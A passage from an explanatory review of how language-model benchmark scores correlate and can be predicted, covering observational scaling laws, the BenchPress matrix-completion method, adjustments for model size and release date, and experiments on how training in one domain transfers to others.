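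A formula can predict a score well without explaining the skill behind it. The largest weight in the subtraction formula is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to. If a model's XWinograd score rose by 10 points and its other scores stayed the same, its predicted subtraction score would rise from 50% to 97%. Pronouns have little to do with subtraction, so XWinograd probably stands in for some other difference between the weak models in the sample.

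The researchers also tested the method on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, holding out the top 10% of models on each. These included GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The method predicted their scores accurately from models that scored more than 10 points lower. But there were fewer than 30 models in all, so the test covers at most three per collection. When the researchers held out the top fifth on AgentBench instead, the curve somewhat underestimated the strongest models' scores. Programming had the largest weight in both formulas. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) later used the same kind of logistic curve to forecast scores on newer agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified.

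The third test was whether the gains from prompting methods are predictable. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and self-consistency takes the most common answer from several attempts, here five. Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each method on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, again using only the 47 weaker models. The formulas give these predictions for two sizes of Llama 2:

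| Prompting method | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 6% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

The predicted gain from chain of thought therefore grows from about 10 points to 44 with ten times the compute. The curves predicted the stronger models' results well, and more reliably than compute did. But on BIG-Bench Hard, compute alone also gave reasonable predictions, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removes much of the noise.

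The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the four emergent tasks remained accurate. Those for GSM8K without chain of thought were somewhat inaccurate, though still better than predictions from compute. This check provides stronger evidence than the other tests because the researchers could not have adjusted their choices to fit models that did not yet exist.

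The method does not account for contamination or for differences in efficiency between models in the same family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* includes differences between families in its statistical model, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* proposes an alternative to the whole approach.

### BenchPress and its two factors

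Observational scaling laws need nearly complete scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. That was practical in 2024, but developers now report results on dozens of benchmarks, and the selection changes from release to release. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) addresses this problem with BenchPress, which predicts any missing score from whatever scores a model already has.

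They gathered scores from release posts, technical reports and public leaderboards. To stop near-duplicates from making prediction too easy, they kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark. They then required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark. The resulting table, from May 2026, covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 (23%) of its cells.

To find the number of factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors. The error was lowest with two. In a stricter test, they removed the newest 17 models from the table, then used the older models and two thirds of each new model's scores to predict the rest of its scores. Two factors were still best when they first converted the scores to log-odds, but one, two and three factors did about equally well on the raw scores.

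In parts of the table with no gaps, two components always explained more than 90% of the variance. This is weaker evidence because those parts are small. The part with the most benchmarks, 13, has only six models, whose scores can vary along at most five dimensions.

Using two factors gives the best predictions from these data, but there may be more than two separate skills. The average model has only 31 scores, which may be too few to estimate a third skill well enough to improve the predictions.

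One of the two factors is general capability. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it, ranging from 0.042 to 0.097. If the weights were equal, each would be 0.087. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated the weights after filling in the table, so most of the scores they are based on are BenchPress-style estimates. But in the reported scores alone, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlate positively with the factor.

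The other factor separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and web research and competition maths at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on it than the much stronger GPT-5.5, so it doesn't rank models by strength. It may partly reflect how much each model was trained on particular kinds of task. The age of the tests may also matter, because two of the benchmarks at the maths and research end are contests from 2026, while the coding end includes older tests.

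### How BenchPress fills in a missing score

BenchPress uses matrix completion, which online services use to predict a person's rating of a film from their other ratings and other viewers' ratings. It first converts percentages to log-odds, so a point counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%, as in the ECI. It also standardises each benchmark.

The starting guess for a missing score is the model's average standing on the benchmarks it has taken. BenchPress then adds a correction,

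u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. Suppose a model is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. On a benchmark with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the starting guess is 77%. If the model's numbers are 0.5 and −0.8 and the benchmark's are 0.2 and 0.75, the correction is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50, and the prediction falls to 67%. The model is strong overall but weak at what this benchmark emphasises.

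Because the u and v values are unknown at first, BenchPress starts with random ones. It holds the benchmarks' values fixed while it finds the best values for the models, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the predictions settle. A small penalty on large values helps prevent it from fitting noise, and BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.

BenchPress describes each model with three numbers, one for its average standing and two for the correction. The finding that two factors predict best came from a simpler completion method that has no separate average.

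### What a median error of 4.6 points means

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and other models' scores. The table below compares BenchPress with other methods on this test.

| Method | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's average score | about 10 |
| Model's average standing | about 8 |
| Observational scaling laws, eight most reported benchmarks | 5.9 |
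| Observational scaling laws, all gaps filled in first | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 given similar models' scores, names hidden | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 given similar models' scores, names shown | 3.5 |

BenchPress has slightly less than half the error of guessing the benchmark's average. GPT-5.5 does better when given the names, perhaps because its training data included information about the models' reputations or their published results.

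The comparison puts observational scaling laws at a disadvantage because they were designed for nearly complete data, and more than three quarters of the table is empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that these laws are better suited to predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table. BenchPress is for cases where the table already contains models of similar strength.

Some of the 4.6-point median error is measurement noise. Rerunning a model can change a benchmark score by 1 to 3 points, and using different test software can change it by more than 5. But some errors are much larger than the median. BenchPress needs an interval about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time, so when it predicts 60%, the true score is typically between the high 40s and the low 70s. That is often precise enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, but not to choose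 between two closely matched models.

BenchPress also ranks models less reliably when their scores are close. It puts two models in the right order 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differ by at least 5 points, but 84% of the time across all pairs without a tie. On a typical benchmark, its predicted top tenth includes 72% of the models that are actually in the top tenth.

The method also works on other collections of scores. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. On a table built from HELM, the error was 2.9 points, only about 30% lower than the 4.1 points from guessing each benchmark's median.

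### Five benchmarks in place of 133

If the benchmarks overlap this much, a developer could run a few of them (a probe set) and predict the scores on the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built probe sets one benchmark at a time, always adding the one that most reduced the overall error. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.9 points. A cheaper set, which replaces three of these with the coding test Aider Polyglot and the maths tests MATH-500 and AIME 2026, had an error of 4.5 points. They also tried all 53,130 possible sets of five from their list of cheap benchmarks, and the best was only 0.1 points better, while randomly chosen sets did clearly worse.

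The figure of 3.9 points is optimistic for two reasons. The researchers chose the probes using the same scores they then predicted, so the probes may predict new scores less accurately. They also counted the probe scores as predictions with zero error, and these could make up as much as a sixth of all the scores.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) notes that, in its own test on this table, choosing a given number of benchmarks may reveal fewer scores than benchmarks chosen, because many models have not been run on all of them. A developer who ran all five could therefore get better predictions than the test suggests for models with missing scores.

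Small probe sets work because most benchmarks have a close substitute. Of 132 benchmarks, 127 have a correlation of at least 0.85, ignoring the sign, with some other benchmark. But some of these correlations are based on only five shared models, and with so few, a search through 30 unrelated benchmarks would usually find at least one such match by chance. In an example from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, correlate at 0.99 across five leading models, which is weak evidence that the tasks require the same skills.

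### Predicting newly released models

A harder test is to predict a new model's scores using only models released before it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this for 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. They revealed 1, 5 or 10 randomly chosen scores for each model and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with 1 revealed score, 4.8 with 5 and 2.6 with 10.

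The last figure makes the method look better than it is. The revealed scores again count as zero error, and half of the 27 models have 34 or fewer known scores, so with ten revealed, often 30% or more of the "predictions" are scores that BenchPress has already seen. The effect is clearest when models with few known scores are set beside models with many:

| Model | Known scores | Error with 1 revealed | With 5 | With 10 |
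|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

For the three models with more than 60 known scores, predictions from ten revealed scores have an error of 4 to 6 points, which is probably a better guide to the error a developer can expect. Most of the improvement comes from the first few scores, which is consistent with the idea that two or three numbers describe most of a model's profile.

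### When the predictions fail

The error varies about fortyfold from model to model. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared models and benchmarks with different characteristics, and also removed parts of the table to see whether the predictions got worse. Predictions for a benchmark were worse when

- models' scores on it varied widely
- few models had taken it
- no other benchmark correlated strongly with it.

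Predictions were less accurate for models that had few known scores, had a low overall level, were not reasoning models, or had a profile unlike any other in the table. Predictions for the newest third of the models were also less accurate when based on the oldest third than when based on the middle third.

Removing every benchmark in the same category as the target, such as all the other maths tests, made no detectable difference to the predictions. This fits Epoch AI's finding that correlations between fields are nearly as high as those within them. A set of safety tests had the weakest link to other benchmarks, and its highest correlation with any of them was 0.62. This is consistent with Ai2's finding that safety scores depend largely on a dimension of their own.

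BenchPress can also estimate how reliable each prediction is from how much data supports it and how much alternative methods disagree. The fifth of predictions it rates most reliable have a median error of 1.8 points. A developer could accept those and run the benchmarks for the rest.

Other prediction methods also do worse as the gap between the known models and the new one grows. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts new models' capabilities through pairwise comparisons with older reference models. On science tasks, the squared error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. Predictions also got worse when the references were newer than the target, so the gap itself matters, not only the greater strength of new models.

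Extrapolation to stronger models is especially risky when the inputs are individual questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests methods that predict a model's total on a benchmark from a carefully chosen tenth of its questions. When the researchers fitted these methods to weaker models and applied them to the top 30%, all but one did worse than averaging a random sample of questions. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts for stronger models may have succeeded because they used whole-benchmark scores, in which the quirks of single questions largely cancel out.

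### Interpolating among chosen benchmarks

Both observational scaling laws and BenchPress interpolate among benchmarks that people chose to build and report. Ruan and colleagues extrapolate to stronger models, but only on tasks for which weaker models have scores. Neither method can predict scores on a benchmark that no model has been tested on, because there would be no scores from which to learn the benchmark's weights. In the test on newly released models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had to leave out any score that BenchPress could not predict. Their table also has little or nothing on speech, robotics or scientific simulators. How far general scores carry over to tasks unlike any benchmark is a separate question.

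The tests cover only published scores. The missing scores, which make up 77% of the table, may be lower because developers may leave out poor results. If they often do, BenchPress will tend to predict scores that are too high for the empty cells, and testing it by hiding published scores can't reveal this error.

A predicted score also can't show what is unusual about a model on that benchmark. Suppose a model's other results suggest 60%, but it would get 85% because its training data contained the questions, or 35% because it can't read the questions' tables. BenchPress would predict about 60% in both cases, and only running the benchmark would reveal the difference.

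## Model size and release date behind the general factor

Developers keep making models larger and training them better, and each new generation tends to do better on almost every test. Two skills with nothing else in common would correlate across models for that reason alone, so a strong first factor doesn't show that maths, coding and chart reading depend on a common ability.

In an invented example, half the models in a table date from 2023 and average 30% on both a maths test and a charts test. The other half date from 2026 and average 80% on both. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between the two tests is 0. Across all the models, the correlation is 0.86.

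Krakauer treats this as a basic difference between testing models and testing people. Psychologists draw their subjects from a natural population, whereas developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. A table that covers several years therefore mixes early models that do poorly on most tests with later ones that do well. Size can have the same effect within a single year, because small and large models released on the same day also differ on most tests.

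### Partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests would agree among models with the same release date, assuming that scores rise with date in a straight line. If r is the correlation between the tests, and a and b are their correlations with date, then

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.7 with release date. Date alone would make them correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which leaves 0.31 of the 0.8. Date also explains 49% of the variance in each test, leaving 51% unexplained. The partial correlation, controlling for date, is therefore 0.31 / 0.51, or 0.61.

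The result depends heavily on how closely scores follow the date. If each test correlated with date at 0.9 instead of 0.7, date alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 between two tests, and the partial correlation would be −0.05.

A partial correlation of 0.61 doesn't rule out a common cause either. Suppose the quality of a model's training accounts for the whole correlation of 0.8. It would then correlate with each test at about 0.89. If date correlates with training quality at 0.78, it will correlate with each test at about 0.7, and the formula will again give 0.61. Adjusting for date removes only the part of the common cause that date tracks.

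### Removing model size from 19 subtasks

In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns tested whether the general factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. The data cover 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Every pair of subtasks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.64.

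For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, with a floor at the score expected from guessing. Size explained the least variance (12%) on a puzzle about who is telling the truth and the most (52%) on a task about humorous changes to names. Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated the differences between subtasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

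Size therefore accounts for part of the positive correlations among benchmark scores, but much of the correlation remains after adjusting for size. Some of the remainder may come from the leaderboard's many near-duplicate models. Copies of one base model share training data as well as size, and the curve removes only the effect of size.

Kearns next ran an ordinary factor analysis with five factors. The largest explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks share, and size explained 47% of the variation in models' positions on it. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, builds size into the analysis. Each of its five capabilities depends on size plus a part of its own:

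capability = w · log(parameters) + ε

Kearns converts the subtask scores to log-odds, after allowing for guessing, and models them as the result of the capabilities. The three largest factors then explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was "illusory" and mainly reflected model size.

The other results in the thesis do not support this conclusion. The structured model uses both log-odds and size, while the ordinary one uses neither. Kearns also fitted a version with log-odds but without size, and its three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion to log-odds therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. All three large factors in the structured model also rise with size, and the model allows factors to correlate, so their correlations may still contain a general factor.

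Kearns also compared how well three methods predict a subtask that they had not used to estimate capabilities. Each subtask took a turn as the target. Kearns fitted the prediction to the 80% of models with the lowest scores on that subtask and tested it on the top 20%:

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
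| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). That test ignores the pairing of results by subtask. A paired test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant. About 70% of the average difference comes from one subtask, which tests the ability to work out when events happened.

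The much larger error for size alone matters more for the common-cause argument. If capability estimates only stood in for size, size should predict the missing scores about as well as the estimates do.

### Removing the date trend

Krakauer adjusted for release date instead, using 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Date explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, with the other three benchmarks in between. After Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive, ranging from 0.47 to 0.90. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

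After adjusting for release date, the average correlation was 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an unadjusted average of 0.82, but 0.82 is also the average reported for a different set of eight benchmarks. The first component explains 90% of the variance in these five benchmarks, which implies an unadjusted average of about 0.87, so release date probably accounts for more of the correlation than the published comparison shows.

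Zhu made a similar adjustment on newer models, whose developers mostly don't publish parameter counts. The scores date from July 2026, and the main analysis uses the 96 configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks (GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and the banking test τ³-Banking) are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with several steps and tools.

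Zhu set the hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis:

| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variance | Passed, at 74.5% |
| The dominant factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variance | Passed, at 50.5% |
| Removing date shrinks the factor's share | A drop of at least 15 points | Failed, at 14.9 points |
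| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | Failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A 95% interval above zero, and gains on most of the four | Passed with linear methods |

The first factor's share of the shared variance comes from a three-factor analysis, because in a one-factor analysis it would be 100% by definition. The three factors have sums of squared loadings of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, which gives the first factor a share of 74.5%. To adjust for release date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by date and repeated the analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

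The drop has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large as estimated. The drop also depends on which models are included: it was 24.1 points with one entry for each of 89 base models, and 16.5 points among 58 models with known training compute. When Zhu adjusted those 58 for compute as well as date, the drop was only 9.3 points. The share measures the first factor relative to the other two, so it can fall less even when the adjustment removes more variance overall.

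Missing the 15-point mark by 0.1 points therefore means little. The mark itself came from a misreading of Kearns. Zhu had taken the fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of removing size, an error that Zhu's appendix corrects.

### Whether economic benchmarks measure something separate

If economic benchmarks tested a distinct ability, they should still group together after the date trend is removed. They didn't under Zhu's rule, parallel analysis, which kept only one factor in the date-adjusted scores. When Zhu extracted three factors instead, all four economic benchmarks had loadings of at least 0.50 on the same one. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, and a coding test that Zhu had not classed as economic had 0.82. The factor is therefore not purely economic, though it may reflect work with tools. The loadings are also imprecise, and the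 interval for τ²-Bench runs from 0.10 to 0.78.

In the prediction test, by contrast, three factors did better than a single average. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with the average, but they were also less accurate overall.

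The two tests can disagree because parallel analysis, with 96 configurations, keeps a second factor only if it is well above chance, while a much weaker pattern can slightly improve a prediction. Using three factors also reduced the error on the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, so the prediction test doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure an ability of their own. A stricter test would hide all four economic benchmarks at once, so that none of them could help to predict another.

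### How much training compute explains

Parameter count and release date are both indirect measures of the resources behind a model. Training compute is a more direct one, though it predicts scores much less well across developers than within a model family. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. Their formula for a model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, is

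log-odds of score = 0.79 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Compute explained 32% of the variation among all the models, and 47% was unrelated to compute, release period or developer.

That remainder represents large differences between models with equal compute. After controlling for period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. In scores, this is the difference between 35% and 65%.

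Compute matters far more over the long run at the frontier. The best model in the early data was Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30%, and the best in the late data was GPT-4.5, with 85%. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between them, and by the formula, that increase alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, but Mertens and colleagues found the same general pattern without those estimates. So compute can explain much of the trend across years, but much less of the difference between two models with similar budgets.

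One reason for those differences is distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The compute recorded for a student therefore leaves out some of the resources that contributed to its capabilities.

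Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the score that 98% of models at each level of compute do not exceed. This ceiling rises steadily with compute. Individual base models are less predictable, and some score lower than others trained with less compute.

On four of the six benchmarks, score ceilings fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's models well. In maths, however, the ceiling at a given level of compute kept rising. At the same compute, later models therefore improved more on some benchmarks than on others, so adjusting scores for release date is not equivalent to adjusting them for compute.

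Size also affects some skills more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), size explained 81% of the variance in factual knowledge scores but only about half the variance in linguistic competence scores, and knowledge scores rose twice as fast with size. Size alone would still make the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.64, because these shares of variance imply correlations with size of 0.90 and about 0.71.

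### Why adjustment also removes real progress

The main objection to these adjustments is that later and larger models really are more capable. Zhu raises this objection for release date, noting that newer models have better data, algorithms and training after the initial stage. If developers improved models' planning, and planning helped on all 12 benchmarks, every score would rise with release date. Adjusting for date would remove much of that gain, even though it came from a single shared ability.

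The same problem arises with children's test scores. Older children do better at arithmetic, reading and memory, so scores on the three correlate strongly in a group aged 6 to 16. Comparing each child with others of the same age lowers the correlations, but the improvement with age is still real.

This also weakens Kearns's reading of the general factor as a stand-in for size. Size can affect scores only by changing what a model can do. It might improve one ability that every subtask needs or many separate abilities at once, and either would produce correlations that shrink when adjusted for size.

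The unadjusted figures, which keep the date trend, suit someone measuring progress since 2023, because that trend is what they want to measure. The adjusted figures are better for choosing between models released in the same month, since release date can't distinguish them.

### What remains after adjustment

| Study | Models | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
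| Krakauer | 19 | Date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | Date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

A large first dimension remains in all three studies, though the sizes of the drops are not comparable because the measures differ. With 19 subtasks, an average correlation of 0.48 means that the first component still explains at least 51% of the variance, compared with 5% if the subtasks were unrelated. Parallel analysis still keeps one factor in Krakauer's and Zhu's adjusted data. In Kearns's data, the number of factors rises from five to six after the adjustment, though the sixth is only just above the cutoff.

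Zhu's prediction test also suggests that a general score reflects much more than a model's release date and size. Date and size together explained 46% of the variance in the hidden economic scores, while a model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77%.

The remaining correlation could have causes other than a common ability. Two models of the same size and release date can differ in the quality of their training data, the skill of their developers or the strength of a teacher model, and any of these can raise many scores at once. None of the three studies measured these differences directly, so their adjustments can't distinguish the effects of these differences from a general ability.

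## What could produce a general factor in machines

A general factor may only summarise test scores, as a price index summarises thousands of prices without causing them. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the scores to correlate. AI models clearly have a psychometric g, but this does not show that they have anything like a psychological g. Psychologists still disagree about whether people have one.

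### Four accounts of human g

Spearman explained the correlations by a single ability, a "mental energy" that every test draws on. In later versions of this explanation, the ability is processing speed or a particular brain network. Krakauer suggests that the closest equivalent in a language model would be a shared mechanism for drawing inferences, which comes from the transformer (the neural network design behind most current models) and from training to predict text. Nearly all the models share this design and training, so the mechanism could explain why some score higher than others only if it worked better in some than in others.

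In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests can correlate even if no single ability underlies them. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 70 of them. Two tests will share about 49, so they will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.70. In a model, the small abilities could be facts and procedures it learned in training. For example, a coding question and a chemistry question may both need arithmetic and careful reading.

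According to mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, skills start out unrelated but help one another develop. If each of two skills ends up at its own potential plus half the other's level, the skills will correlate at 0.8 even if their potentials are unrelated. In an AI model, this would happen during training, for example if learning to code made it easier to learn logic.

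Process overlap theory (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) holds that each test requires several mental processes, and that many tests share a few of these, such as keeping information in mind. A weakness in one of the shared processes lowers many scores at once. A possible counterpart in AI models is the length of text they can reason over coherently. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that gains on Epoch's capability index may depend largely on this length.

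All four accounts can produce the same correlations, but they differ about what happens when training improves one skill:

| Account | Possible counterpart in a model | Effect of training on one domain |
|---|---|---|
| Single ability | One mechanism behind all answers | If the ability improves, every score rises |
| Overlapping samples | Many learned facts and procedures | Other scores rise in proportion to what the tasks share |
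| Mutualism | Skills that make other skills easier to learn | Later training in other domains works better |
| Process overlap | A few widely needed processes, such as sustained reasoning | Other scores rise if the improved process was holding them back |

### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of principal components, reduces the question to two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to do completely unrelated work to improve each ability, and they do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

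AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text, then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

The general factor, g, could be an ability inside the model (the deep explanation) or how much a developer spends across the board (the contingent explanation). A company with a large budget can buy more maths problems and more coding exercises, so both scores rise together. Model size and release date can produce the same pattern. Benchmark correlations look much the same under either explanation, and the one-factor model, z = a·g + u, fits both, so the scores alone can't show why they rose together.

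If scores on a task that no developer had trained for still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. Burnham sees two difficulties with this test: outsiders don't know what the training data contain, and benchmarks on which top models do badly tend to get more attention. Epoch AI has since found that models are improving at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers probably did not train them on.

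Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data. This suggests a contingent world, but they might do the same if training on one task carried over well to others. Burnham sees the component that separates Claude from other models as slight further evidence for the contingent world.

Researchers can get more direct evidence from an experiment that psychologists can't run on people. They can make several copies of a model, train each on a different subject and test every copy on all the subjects.

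### Training on maths alone

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that earned a reward. In maths, a program can check the final answer and give the reward.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, on maths problems only. One copy learned by RL. Another learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They tested both on maths, on other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The table gives average scores in per cent:

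| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper reports 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.) Both copies gained more than 20 points in maths, but on the last group of tests one improved and the other got much worse. In a purely deep world this could not happen, because anything that raised maths would raise the rest. Some of the losses probably come from answers in the wrong form, since the imitating copy scored only 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up information.

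One planning test, ACPBench, accounts for much of the gain in other reasoning. Both copies improved on it from 10.7% to more than 65%. On the other three tests, the RL copy gained 9.5 points and the imitating copy gained 0.9.

Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation does more damage because it changes the model's internal activity more. On maths, their measure of this change was 19.2 for the imitating copy and 8.5 for the RL copy. But on the tests that need little reasoning, where the imitating copy lost so much, the figures were almost equal, at 38.2 and 36.9, so the size of the change doesn't explain those losses well.

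Other maths-only experiments gave conflicting results for RL. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), RL on maths also improved coding, even though the models had already learned to reason by imitation. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of RL on maths raised maths accuracy by 1.74 points and lowered accuracy elsewhere by 0.31, and further training widened the gap.

### Transfer between many domains

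Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained four copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base by RL, each on 5,000 examples from one domain. The logic examples are puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzle set mixes 36 other kinds of task. The gains, in percentage points, were:

| Training data | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
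|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Maths data and logic data raised the maths score by almost the same amount. If a single ability determined both scores, the two kinds of data should also have raised the logic score about equally, but one raised it by 9 points and the other by 77.

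The order of training mattered too. A model that learned science and then maths fell from 38.3% to 25.4% on the science test, about what guessing would give. A model that learned maths first reached 40.8%.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with two larger Qwen models and six domains. Maths, code and science improved after training on other domains. Logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output improved much only after training on examples from the same domain.

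They also compared finished models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained mainly on maths, scored 47.5% on the 2024 AIME maths competition, while the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 34.9%. On Zebra Puzzle, a set of logic-grid puzzles, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the six-domain model scored 45.2%. The puzzle test gives partial credit, so a score this low suggests that Open-Reasoner-Zero often failed to give a usable answer.

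Studies of other kinds of task also find partial transfer:

- *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a command-line terminal responds. Its score on terminals rose by 14 points, and its scores on search, software and tool-calling environments rose by 5 to 12.
- In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained in one environment usually made modest gains in others, but sometimes got worse.
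- With visual tasks, *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on a broad set of problems carried over well, while training on geometry carried over less and sometimes did harm. A model could learn a default strategy that was wrong for the new task.
- *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each pairing of four domains. In nine of twelve cases, this minimum was above the untrained model's accuracy. Maths helped the other domains most, and database queries gained least from them.

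### Better reasoning or better-formed answers

Some of this transfer has little to do with reasoning. Base models often fail to put their answers where the scoring program looks for them, and RL on almost any subject can fix that. Yang and colleagues' model scored about 10% on the science test GPQA before maths training and 20% after, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

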